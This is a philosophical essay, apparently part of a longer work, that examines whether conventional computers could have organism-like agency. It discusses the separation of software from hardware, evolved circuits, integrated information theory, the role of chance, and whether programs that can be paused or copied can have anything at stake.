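A computer's processor reads instructions, but the instructions do not build the processor. Jaeger argues that organisms differ essentially because they have no separation of hardware and software. Pattee gives a more qualified account, in which the difference between genes and the rest of the cell is necessary to life because a cell without a stored description could not reliably pass on a new structure. Rocha (2001), in *Evolution with Material Symbol Systems*, similarly concludes that open-ended evolution needs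 symbols, as well as bodies that form through the self-organisation of matter. So cells do have something like software, but cells also make the machinery that reads it.

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised the genome of one species of bacterium and put it into a cell of a closely related species. The cell's machinery read the new genome, and the cell's descendants had the proteins of the species that the genome came from. This resembles installing an operating system, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a cell's code and body are inseparable. But the genome needed a living, compatible cell to read it, and it then replaced that cell's machinery with its own, whereas installing an operating system does not replace the processor.

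Clark and colleagues used a simulated chemistry called stringmol to test whether a program could have semantic closure. Its "molecules" are strings of characters that act as small programs. A genome string encodes the other strings. A copier copies the genome, and an expressor translates it using a lookup table, which does the job of the transfer RNAs. The genome also encodes the expressor, so the table helps to produce its own replacements. Strings decay at random, and the system dies out unless it keeps making new ones.

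Across 500 runs, Clark and colleagues found 39 cases in which mutant strings completely replaced one or more of the original types while the system went on reproducing. The original genome remained in 16 of these cases. In one case, a copying error produced a mutant genome, from which the system made a new expressor. This expressor read the original genome differently, producing more expressors like itself and a changed copier that still worked. The mutant genome did not last, but the system continued to read the original genome in the new way.

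So an ordinary computer can run a program in which coded instructions build their own reader. But in Stringmol, this loop does not include the simulator or the chip, and the strings can change neither. The simulator gives the 33 basic instructions their meaning. Clark and colleagues also note that the strings do not control the rates of mutation and decay. In a cell, by contrast, chemistry is the only thing below the loop that gives the code its meaning.

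### Jaeger's argument from separation

Jaeger argues, roughly, that a program deals only with symbols because the computer isolates it from the physical details of the machine. The program can affect anything else only through a person or through equipment that turns symbols into movement. People design this equipment and the rules for using it, whereas an organism grows its own sensors and limbs. In Jaeger's view, putting the program in a robot does not help, because the robot's cameras and motors also come from outside. Jaeger applies this argument to anything that runs on a digital stored-program computer, regardless of its complexity or the size of its training data.

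A program's results do not depend on the details of individual electrons, but the argument is too quick to conclude that the program is therefore cut off from the hardware. The review *Emergence* (2025) points out that changing a computer's code reliably controls the physical state of the hardware, whatever single electrons do. The hardware's state can also affect what the software does. Most modern processors measure their own temperature, and software or built-in control code slows them down when they get too hot. People designed this crude form of self-protection, but it connects symbols to the condition of the machine without a person in between.

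The point about equipment is true of today's robots. But a person who hears through a cochlear implant did not grow it, and is no less an agent when acting on what it picks up. Jaeger could answer that the person grew everything else, but that answer relies on self-production rather than on the separation of software from hardware. If a robot's program ran a factory that made its cameras, motors and chips, the software would have produced the equipment, even though every chip still kept software separate from hardware.

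To overcome the limitation, Jaeger says, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. This would take three things:

- a computer architecture that supports intrinsic goals, which nobody yet knows how to design
- a different way of computing that stays as general as possible without strictly separating hardware from software, towards which Jaeger regards brain-inspired "neuromorphic" chips as a tiny first step
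- materials that are much easier to reconfigure than any available now

Jaeger doubts that anyone will meet these demands soon, if at all. But they are demands on engineers and scientists, and none of them involves a contradiction. Engineers don't yet know how to design the architecture or make the right materials, and both are gaps in know-how. The demand for a new way of computing goes further, because a machine that met it would no longer be a conventional computer. If agency requires giving up the separation of software from hardware, the architecture of conventional computers rules out agency. Jaeger also argues more generally, drawing on Rosen, that no algorithm can fully capture an organism. That argument would apply even if engineers met all three demands, so it needs separate support.

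### Software-like levels in nature

The contrast also assumes that separation is peculiar to artificial machines. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, question this. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Rosas and colleagues call such a level causally closed. (This is a different idea from closure of constraints, which concerns how parts maintain one another.)

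To make it exact, let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a coarser description calculated from X. The level Z is causally closed if the detailed past of X is no better at predicting the future of Z than the past of Z alone:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation is about prediction, but Rosas and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when Z meets their definition of causal closure. If X omits something relevant, however, good predictions do not guarantee control.

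Rosas and colleagues give the example of a model gas with n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step the model picks a molecule at random and, with probability q, moves it to the other chamber. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Otherwise it stays the same. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are in the left chamber, not on which ones, so the count is causally closed. They also find software-like levels in models of magnets and in random walks on networks.

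These are mathematical models, not measurements of organisms. There is some reason to expect similar levels in living things, because an organism has to control itself, and it is much easier to heat water than to steer a single molecule in it. The genetic code is a plausible example, since a codon normally yields the same amino acid whichever of the many matching transfer RNA molecules arrives at the ribosome.

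The gas is causally closed even though it has no code and nothing in it reads instructions, so few people would say that it runs software in the ordinary sense. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that they are exploring what follows if causal closure is treated as sufficient for software. Their work doesn't show that cells run programs. But organisms probably have some independence from microscopic detail too, so the work makes it implausible that such independence rules out agency.

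*Computation as Organisation* (2026) is closer to Jaeger's view of how life works. It argues that in living systems, memory, processing and execution happen together through the interaction of materials, rather than in separate stages. But it gives life no special status, because by its criteria a system computes as long as its organisation persists, and non-living systems can also do this, if only briefly or locally.

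### A circuit that depended on its chip

If engineers impose the separation, it should be possible to build electronics without it. Thompson did so with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits software can reconfigure. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, each of which could act as a logic gate. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the cells did and how they connected.

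A desktop computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit on how much its average output differed between the tones. High-scoring strings were more likely to be used to make the next generation, with some random changes. The circuit had no clock to time the tones. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to distinguish, and many people thought the task was impossible. By about generation 4,100, after two to three weeks, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

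Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when they were held constant. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also used the behaviour of transistors between fully on and fully off, whereas designers of logic circuits normally keep them in one of those two states.

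This made the circuit less portable. It worked across the range of about 10°C that the chip had gone through during the experiment, but made errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or open windows cooled it to 23.5°C. When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after another 100 generations performance was perfect again. Thompson suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, but did not test this in the 1996 experiment.

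Thompson's 1,800 bits were as easy to copy as any other file, but what they did depended on the piece of silicon that held them, much as a gene's effect depends on the cell around it. The chip was a commercial digital one. No law of nature keeps software and hardware apart in electronics. Engineers maintain the separation with check bits, safety margins and extra silicon so that they can understand, test and move programs. Researchers who propose mortal computation, in which a program is lost when its hardware fails, would give up some of these benefits to save energy.

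Giving up the separation does not produce agency, however. Thompson's circuit did not make or repair any part of itself. A scoring formula set the standard it had to meet, and a wrong answer did it no harm. Keeping the separation also does not prevent a machine from building itself. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing automaton keeps a stored description separate from the machinery that follows it, as a cell does. A program that ran its own chip factory could run equally well on chips from another factory, but that would not by itself count against its being an agent. The bacterial genome in the 2010 experiment also worked in another species' cell, and that is no reason to deny that bacteria are agents.

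## Data transfer, digital steps and noise: does the physics of the chip matter?

Thompson's circuit used electrical effects that designers of digital chips normally suppress. Some scientists and philosophers think such physical details matter in themselves. They think a conventional chip is the wrong kind of physical system for living-like agency, however good its programs are, because it separates memory from the processor, runs in clocked steps and suppresses noise. Each of these features is absent from some machines, so they could at most show that certain architectures rule out such agency, not that it is impossible in all machines.

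### One layer on two kinds of chip

In a neural network, each simulated neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results:

y_j = f(w_1j·x_1 + w_2j·x_2 + … + w_nj·x_n)

The x's are the inputs, w_ij is the weight that links input i to neuron j, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has nearly 17 million weights. A GPU works through them roughly as follows.

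1. The memory controller copies a block of weights from the main memory chips, which sit beside the processor, into a cache on the processor itself.
2. A core copies part of the block into its own small memory and then into registers.
3. The core's arithmetic units multiply the weights by the inputs and add each product to a running total.
4. The core writes the results back to memory, and the same circuits start on another block of neurons.

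A simulated neuron has no hardware of its own. It consists of numbers in memory, and the transistors that update those numbers also update thousands of other neurons.

A memristor crossbar computes the same sum without moving the weights. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past, and which keeps that resistance when the power is off. The crossbar is a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. Engineers set each memristor's conductance, G_ij, which is how easily it lets current through, to represent one weight. Other circuits apply the inputs to the rows as voltages. The current through a memristor is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that flow into the same column wire add up:

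I_j = G_1j·V_1 + G_2j·V_2 + … + G_nj·V_n

Suppose a column has two memristors, with conductances of 50 and 30 microsiemens, and their rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The currents through them are 10 and 3 microamps, which add up to 13 in the column. All the columns add their currents at the same time. A conductance cannot be negative, so designers often use two memristors for each weight and subtract one current from the other. Most crossbars also need converters between digital numbers and analogue signals, and these can use up much of the energy the crossbar saves.

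The crossbar is one kind of compute-in-memory, a group of designs that *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) describes as a challenge to the von Neumann separation of storage and arithmetic. In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) present it as suitable hardware for programs that cannot outlive their machine.

### What it costs to move a weight

When a language model generates text, it typically needs all its weights for every token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) works out the cost for a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. It assumes a low-power type of memory common in phones, which needs about 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit:

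14 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits per byte × 20 pJ per bit ≈ 2.24 joules per token

Memory in data centres uses less energy. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI chip, gives a figure of 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a kind of memory that manufacturers stack beside AI processors. At that rate, the same fetch takes about 0.39 joules. Data centres also process many users' requests together, so one fetch serves many tokens.

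Discussions of the energy used to move data often rely on older numbers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an estimate of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits, but that estimate is for chips from the late 2000s, and HBM3e memory needs about 220. Ororbia and Friston put the power for moving data at nearly 100 times that for the arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (2026) instead compares levels of memory in modern GPUs, and finds that reading main memory takes about three times as much energy as reading the shared cache and eight times as much as reading the small memory in each core. Memory bandwidth also limits how fast models can generate text, as *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains, and it improves more slowly than arithmetic speed.

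Part of the energy needed to transfer data depends on how far it travels. In *RPU*'s model, moving a bit one millimetre across a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules, slightly more than activating the row of cells that holds it. The proposed chip would use smaller memories, still separate from the processor, that need 1.45 picojoules per bit, less than half the figure for HBM3e. The physical minimum for erasing a bit is far lower. According to Landauer's principle, which Ororbia and Friston discuss, it is at least three billionths of a picojoule at room temperature.

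All this makes AI use more energy, but it is hard to see how that could prevent agency. A mouse uses several times as much energy as a lizard of the same weight and is no less an agent.

### Integrated information theory

The more serious argument is about cause and effect. When a language model processes a passage, its attention mechanism lets tokens affect how the model represents other tokens. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report led by Google DeepMind (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), points out that the transistors computing one part of this mechanism do not act back on the transistors computing another. A fixed schedule activates them in sequence and moves data between them. The hardware therefore mostly passes data in one direction at a time, even though many parts of the algorithm depend on one another.

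Integrated information theory treats the physics of the chip as decisive for consciousness. It starts from how a system's present state limits what its past could have been and what its future can be. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of the system's influence on itself disappears when the system is split into parts in the way that loses the least. A heap of sand scores about zero because the whole does only what its grains do separately.

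Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the point with a network of four logic units that affect one another and a 117-unit computer built to produce exactly the same outputs. The network has a Φ of 391.25 "ibits", the theory's own unit, and the computer has less than 6. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the computer as a whole has a Φ of zero. Only small groups of its gates have any integrated structure, and that structure would be the same whatever network the computer was simulating.

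Under the theory, we examine a system at every level of description and pick the level with the highest Φ. The simulated network is one such level, so the philosopher David Chalmers asked why the computer does not have the network's score. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) set out the answer in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. The simulated units affect one another only through underlying components such as the processor, so Φ stays low at every level. *Consciousness* (2014), an earlier defence of the theory, compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

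*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that, by the theory's standards, an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious, so none of this depends on carbon.

The theory applies to agency only with a further step, which *Only what exists can cause* supplies. The paper argues that a system with no integrated structure of its own does not exist as a single thing, and that what does not exist "cannot cause". If that is right, a conventional computer is not an agent even in the thin sense. But the argument will persuade only people who already accept the theory's account of existence. By ordinary standards, a computer that steers a car causes it to turn, whatever the computer's Φ.

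High Φ does not seem to be enough for agency either. Chandaria and colleagues describe a lattice of six on-off units with a Φ of 11,452 ibits. The lattice produces none of its own parts, and nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) agrees with the theory that digital simulations lack consciousness, but identifies the same gap, which is that the theory measures causal power and does not measure whether the system has to work to hold itself together. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a bacterium, because the number of ways to split a system grows too fast with the number of parts, so we also do not know how the standard example of living-like agency would score.

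### Wiese's argument from causal flow

In 2024, the philosopher Wanja Wiese reached a similar conclusion about von Neumann machines, starting from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical description of systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. The principle separates a system's internal states from the external states around it. These affect each other through a boundary of sensory and active states. A system that persists keeps to a narrow range of conditions, as a human body stays near 37°C. Mathematically, one can describe such a system as predicting its sensory input and acting to make the predictions come true.

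Wiese finds four features that conscious organisms have on this description and most present computers lack:

- The hardware tightly constrains the computation.
- The computation costs relatively little energy.
- The causal links between the physical states match the links in the computation.
- The computation helps to keep the system in existence.

Wiese does not think consciousness requires the first two features. Consciousness may have evolved several times in quite different bodies, which suggests that hardware details matter little. Efficiency may explain what natural selection favoured without being part of consciousness itself. Wiese suspects that the fourth feature, which is close to precariousness, is too strong a requirement, which leaves the third.

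Suppose a computer simulates an animal and its surroundings. Some numbers in the computer's memory represent the animal's internal states, others its senses, and others the world outside. In a real animal, internal states act directly on some of the states at its boundary with the world, but in the computer one stored number never acts on another, because the processor has to read the first and then change the second. In Wiese's thought experiment, a surgeon could in principle remove a brain, or a silicon replica with the brain's causal structure, and connect it to another body. But nobody could cut the simulated brain out of a von Neumann computer, since the same processor runs both the brain and its surroundings. Someone could copy the program into a robot, but the original hardware would stay behind. Wiese admits that people will probably keep disagreeing about how much this matters.

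The physics of the chip seems to matter little for agency. Signals in a bacterium also travel through intermediaries, since a sugar receptor influences the flagella only through proteins that diffuse through the cell. Shared machinery is common in cells too. A ribosome reads copies of one gene after another, much as a GPU's circuits process one block of neurons after another, and the DNA that stores the instructions is a separate molecule. If bacteria are agents, separate memory and time-shared machinery cannot rule out agency on their own. The ribosome differs from the GPU in that the cell makes its own ribosomes, but that difference concerns self-production rather than the physics of the chip.

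Both arguments also have to assume that agency requires consciousness to get from "computers are not conscious" to "computers are not agents". Jaeger's account of bacteria as agents does not need that assumption. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) suggests a link in the other direction, with consciousness bound up with genuine agency in systems for which something is at stake. If consciousness requires agency, a system without consciousness might still be an agent. The same paper argues that metabolism is necessary and that the right causal organisation would not be enough, so rewiring the chip would not meet that requirement.

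### Neuromorphic hardware in 2026

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of nervous systems, should interest anyone who thinks causal structure matters. Chandaria and colleagues describe an ideal version with no central clock. Each artificial neuron stays silent until its inputs push it past a threshold, then sends a pulse, or spike, to its neighbours. Memristors store the weights where the chip uses them. Chandaria and colleagues consider physical integration more likely in such hardware than in a GPU.

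The products on sale are closer to ordinary computers. Sparxity, a Dresden company called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, sells racks of a chip named SpiNNaker2. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports the company's own figures of 70,000 chips built, 12 racks deployed and 30 customers. Each chip contains 152 Arm cores and saves energy by skipping work that a model does not need. But an Arm core is a conventional processor, from the same family as those in most phones, and it fetches its instructions from memory. In this respect, SpiNNaker2 is many small von Neumann machines that exchange messages.

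In September 2026 BrainChip (2026) launched a neuromorphic card that fits into a desktop or industrial PC and described its technology as "fully digital". In *WRC2026*, 魏 (2026) reports from the World Robot Conference that brain-inspired computing is entering robotics through perception and low-level control. Its main attraction is lower power consumption. At the conference, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could afford the electricity for 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots that compute the way today's do.

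"Neuromorphic" covers several features that engineers can adopt separately. For example, a chip can send spikes without using memristors or giving up digital signals. A crossbar would come closer to meeting the requirements of integrated information theory, but it would be no closer than a GPU to producing its own parts.

Integration may not require special hardware. Chandaria and colleagues suggest looking at a system's larger modules instead of its transistors. If many modules read from and write to a shared state, a disturbance in one should spread widely, and cutting the main links should make the whole system lose coherence instead of getting slightly worse. Researchers could test both predictions on an AI agent running on ordinary servers.

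### Clocked steps and continuous change

The voltages in a digital chip change continuously, but the program's state is defined only at the ticks of the clock. A computation in this sense is a sequence of steps, and the algorithm does not specify how long a step takes.

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think brains compute in a fundamentally different way, a view they call biological computationalism. They summarize it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They attribute three properties to biological computation.

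It is hybrid, which means that discrete events and continuous processes shape each other. A standard simplified model of a neuron has this mixture:

τ·dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + R·I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and V₀ is its resting value. I is the input current, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest. V changes smoothly until it reaches a threshold. Then the neuron fires a spike, which is a discrete event, and V drops back. Bacteria also combine continuous and discrete changes. The smoothly varying concentration of a signalling protein controls a flagellar motor that switches between two directions of rotation.

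Biological computation is also scale-inseparable, meaning no clean boundary separates the algorithm from the physical material that carries it out. Ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain influence one another, and a change at the lower levels changes the computation.

Finally, it is metabolically grounded. The brain has a limited energy supply, which affects how it learns, what it can represent and which patterns of activity are stable. Milinkovic and Aru summarise their position as "the algorithm is the substrate" in brains.

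A digital chip can approximate the neuron model by replacing smooth change with small steps:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ)·(V₀ − V(t) + R·I)

If τ is 20 milliseconds and there is no input, the voltage's distance from rest should shrink to 95.123% of its initial value after one millisecond. Simulating that millisecond in a single step gives 95%, ten steps of a tenth of a millisecond give 95.111%, and more steps reduce the error further. Greater accuracy would not satisfy Milinkovic and Aru, because they object that the chip simulates the function of the continuous process without containing such a process.

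They say they are not arguing for "biology or nothing", because a machine made of other materials would qualify if its computing were hybrid, scale-inseparable and grounded in energy constraints. If agency requires these properties, the barrier is one of architecture, not principle. Campero and colleagues, who include Aru, reach the same conclusion about the claim that consciousness requires analogue processing. If true, that claim would rule out consciousness on digital machines but leave open the possibility of conscious neuromorphic AI.

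*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinkovic and Aru do not fully establish why these properties should be part of what consciousness is, since they might only be how biology happens to produce it. The objection is stronger for agency, which their theory does not set out to explain. In their summary, metabolic grounding means that energy limits shape the computation, not that the system maintains itself. A phone that slows its processor when the battery runs low roughly meets that description, but it does not produce or repair itself.

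A processor doesn't need a clock. In the 1990s, engineers at the University of Manchester built versions of the Arm processor without one, in which each circuit signals the next when it finishes. These chips ran ordinary programs, and nobody considered them closer to agency than the clocked versions.

### Chance in organisms and in programs

Digital circuits correct small random disturbances at every gate. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, the biologists Raymond and Denis Noble (2025) argue that organisms, in contrast, harness chance by generating random variation, constraining it and selecting from it in pursuit of a goal.

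Their main example is the immune system. When an unfamiliar microbe invades, the body may have no antibody that fits it well. A feedback loop then raises the mutation rate in certain immune cells to around a million times the normal level, but only in a small region of DNA that determines the shape of the antibody. The cells produce many random variants, and those whose antibodies bind the invader better are more likely to survive and multiply. The resulting antibody only has to fit well enough to work.

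Noble and Noble find the same pattern at many levels, from the random opening and closing of ion channels, through nerve cells and decision-making, to social life, in which people and animals anticipate one another. They propose that an organism facing a new problem uses chance to produce options and then compares the options with the problem. This would explain how a free choice can be both unpredictable and rational. They call parts of this account speculation, and they use the immune system as an analogy for choice, not as evidence of how choice works.

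In their view, a programmer cannot produce agency by adding random numbers to an algorithm, because people would have put the randomness there, whereas an organism develops its own use of it. A machine would have to reproduce the whole process by which organisms harness chance at several levels. They call this difficult but "not impossible", and they want regulation in case somebody succeeds. Since they leave the possibility open, they are describing an engineering obstacle, or at most an architectural one.

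Programs already do some of what Noble and Noble describe. A language model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. Noble and Noble dismiss merely adding chance in this way, but other software adjusts its randomness to suit a goal. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the best. Under a rule that the engineer Ingo Rechenberg devised in the 1970s, the program makes larger changes when more than a fifth of recent attempts were improvements, and smaller ones otherwise. Like the immune response, such a program uses feedback to adjust the amount of variation and tests the results.

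Noble and Noble also compare agency to poker, where players must cope with uncertainty about one another, rather than to chess. But in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker by choosing among actions at random, with calculated probabilities. Poker still has fixed rules, though, unlike much of life.

The objection from origins also applies to the complaint that people put the randomness in the machine, since an immune cell inherited its method of mutating antibody genes. The remaining argument is that agency needs chance at many levels. Programs on present chips use chance while the transistors suppress it, whereas in a cell chance plays a part at every level down to single molecules. Noble and Noble give no separate reason why agency needs chance at the lowest levels.

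*Life as Plasmas* offers one possible reason why the physics of the chip would matter. Thermal noise constantly pushes a physical system into slightly different states, so the system is always using its capacity to respond to disturbance. In a digital machine, what would have happened in other states remains hypothetical. This is true of the program's states, but noise also constantly disturbs the voltages in the machine's gates.

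### A real difference need not be a relevant one

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) give a general reply to arguments of this kind. They argue against biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being a living organism, which Anil Seth defends in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. For any feature that supposedly sets organisms apart, they ask whether machines really cannot have it and whether it matters for consciousness. People often show that a difference exists and then assume that it matters. Human brains use biological mechanisms to add whole numbers, for example, but a calculator adds them without any.

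Klatzmann and Doerig apply this to the argument from chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. A digital computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it cannot follow the exact path of a continuous chaotic system for long. They reply that chaotic systems still have stable long-run patterns, which a computer can reproduce. For example, weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but climate models capture how storms form and how large they grow.

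For example, suppose you start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by one part in ten billion will typically produce unrelated values after about 35 rounds. But from almost any starting point, one third of the values will be below 0.25 in the long run. A computer can still get that proportion right even if it gets every individual value wrong after the first few dozen.

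This works less well for another chaotic rule, which doubles x and drops the whole-number part. A computer stores x as a limited string of binary digits, and each doubling removes one, so after fifty or sixty rounds the sequence usually reaches zero and stays there. With exact arithmetic, it would have wandered for ever. Adding a tiny random number at each step restores the long-run pattern. Digital machines can preserve the statistics of chaotic systems, as Klatzmann and Doerig say, but sometimes only with the right method.

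The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming fairly straight for about a second, tumbling, and setting off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising. This is a clear case of harnessed chance, and to feed, the cell seems to need only the right statistical pattern of tumbles, whatever their exact sequence. A small robot with a light sensor and a random number generator could find a lamp in the same way. If the robot is not an agent in the biological sense, the quality of its random numbers is not the reason.

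Klatzmann and Doerig set aside the old question of whether a simulated hurricane is wet. That question is harder to avoid for agency, because a simulation can reproduce the statistics of a metabolism without repairing anything in the computer that runs it. They also ask defenders of autopoiesis, like those of chaos, to specify which capacities it makes possible and how these affect consciousness. That is reasonable in a debate about consciousness, but self-maintenance is relevant to living-like agency by definition, since the agent's goals have to arise from it. The distance between memory and processor is not part of that definition, and neither are clocks or noise. Anyone who thinks one of these features rules out agency has to show that a machine with it could not maintain itself.

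## Pausing, copying and the need to keep going

Conventional computers can stop, which bears directly on self-maintenance. An operator can halt a program between two instructions, save its state to disk and resume it a year later on another machine. A bacterium whose chemistry halted would normally die long before the year was up. Several philosophers think this difference is the source of goals and values, because only the organism has something to lose.

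### Needful freedom

The idea owes most to the philosopher Hans Jonas, author of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Jonas argued that an organism has a kind of freedom because its metabolism lets it replace its atoms and remain the same organism. But it also has to keep replacing them, or it falls apart. Jonas called this combination needful freedom. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* quotes his line that for an organism "to be going is its very existence".

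Di Paolo's review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas* explains that, on this view, metabolism already brings values into the world, because it divides things into those that affect whether the organism stays viable and those that do not. Jonas thought we can recognise this concern in other organisms only because we are alive and know need from the inside. A disembodied mind might treat an organism's needs as just a convenient way to describe its chemistry. This part of the argument is hard to use against machines, because we know only human need from the inside. We have to infer that a bacterium has needs too, and somebody could also try to make that inference about a robot.

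Hverven (2021) describes Jonas's reading of metabolism as a central inspiration for enactivism, the school of cognitive science that made precariousness one of its main concepts. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Roughly, a whole system can break up, a process can stop when other processes no longer support it, and the supply of energy can fail. Their example is a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares in which simple rules determine whether each square is "live" or "dead" at the next step. A glider consists of five live squares and re-forms one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Deleting one of the five normally destroys it, and so do most collisions. Yet anyone running the game can pause it for a century and the glider will carry on afterwards, so something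 that is fragile while it runs can still be paused without harm.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard distinguishes two ways a system can keep itself going. A candle flame can do so only by burning. A bacterium changes what it does as conditions change. It swims on when the sugar concentration rises and tumbles when the concentration falls, and either action would be harmful in the other situation. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the cell maintains its ability to maintain itself. Di Paolo made the related point in 2005 that survival is the only standard for a system that merely exists or fails to exist, while a system that responds when its situation gets worse can do better or worse while it lives.

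Switching between actions also makes mistakes possible. *E. coli* swims towards some sugar-like molecules that it cannot digest. A flame cannot go wrong like this, so defenders of self-maintenance can better explain why a flame has no goals. This explanation does not depend on evolution. Christensen and Bickhard's *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* starts from how living systems are organised, whereas the dominant account of biological function starts from why their parts evolved.

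### The argument from pausing and copying

The argument against programs has three premises:

- Mortality: things can matter only to a system that can cease to exist.
- Storage: people can stop any program, store it and reload it without loss.
- Link: if people can store and reload a system without loss, it cannot cease to exist in the sense that matters.

It follows that nothing matters to a program. The argument depends on a link that people often leave out. Programs do cease to exist in the ordinary sense when someone deletes every copy.

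A program that can pause does not need to stay active. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth points out that only the order of an algorithm's steps matters, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two of them. Living systems, by contrast, have to resist decay all the time. Being able to copy a program also suggests that there is no single thing to lose, since another copy can take over.

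Liu (2026), in *Time Without Death*, combines the two in a test of "resettability", or whether anyone outside a system can reset it, roll it back or save it by copying. Engineers have long written programs that "die", such as those a genetic algorithm deletes for performing poorly. But the experimenter decides which ones die and can restore them, so Liu does not count this as real mortality. Liu accepts that machines can learn to behave as mortal beings do, for instance by leaving records for their successors, but predicts that death will not affect a machine's motivation unless its own end is inescapable.

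To test this, Liu let simulated learners observe the deaths of others and then gave them a chance to provide for a successor to their own disadvantage. Learners that would be lost for good provided for a successor at a rate of about 0.95, compared with about 0.05 for learners that could be copied. The rules inside the simulation changed the learners' behaviour even though Liu could have reset the programs and reversed every death. The experiment is therefore evidence that facing loss changes what a learner does, and evidence against the idea that the loss has to be irreversible from outside the simulation as well as within it.

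The storage premise is also weaker than it looks. Reloading a program restores only its last saved state. An AI agent that has kept notes for a month since its last backup will lose those notes if its server fails. A copy also may not protect the original. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, and starvation is still bad for each. If each running copy of a program is an individual, its backup is more like a twin than a way for it to survive. If the individual is the program that all the copies share, losing one copy may not harm it. Barandiaran and Almendros find it unclear which of these a language model is, and the argument from copying depends on the answer.

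### Programs that die with their hardware

In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed computers for which the storage premise would be false (described in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). A neural network would learn on hardware whose connections and components vary between devices in unmeasured ways. What it learned would work only on that device, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Hinton called this mortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal by comparison, because its weights can run on any suitable machine.

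A small example shows what ties the learning to the device. Suppose two analogue components receive 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their currents should add up to 13 microamps. On device A, manufacturing flaws make the first component conduct 10% more than its setting and the second 20% less. The device learns settings of 50 and 25 microsiemens, which give the right total:

0.2 × (1.1 × 50) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 25) = 11 + 2 = 13

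On device B, the first component conducts 10% less than its setting and the second 20% more. The same settings now give the wrong total:

0.2 × (0.9 × 50) + 0.1 × (1.2 × 25) = 9 + 3 = 12

Nobody had to measure or correct device A's flaws, because learning compensated for them. This saves energy, since digital chips use energy to keep every bit exact, and most also use it to move weights to and from memory. Ororbia and Friston add that the hardware would be cheaper to make.

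When such a device fails, its knowledge and behaviour are lost too, including what Ororbia and Friston call its "quirks". While the device still worked, engineers could train a second one to imitate its answers, but only approximately. This kind of mortality comes in degrees. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on the temperature of the room, and according to *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Thompson later tried to remove that dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

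Kleiner finds two possible readings of what Hinton means by mortal computation. On the weaker reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows. On the stronger reading, it uses properties of the hardware that no Turing machine has. Kleiner's own definition is that a computation is immortal if it is a combination of the basic operations in a processor's instruction set, and mortal otherwise.

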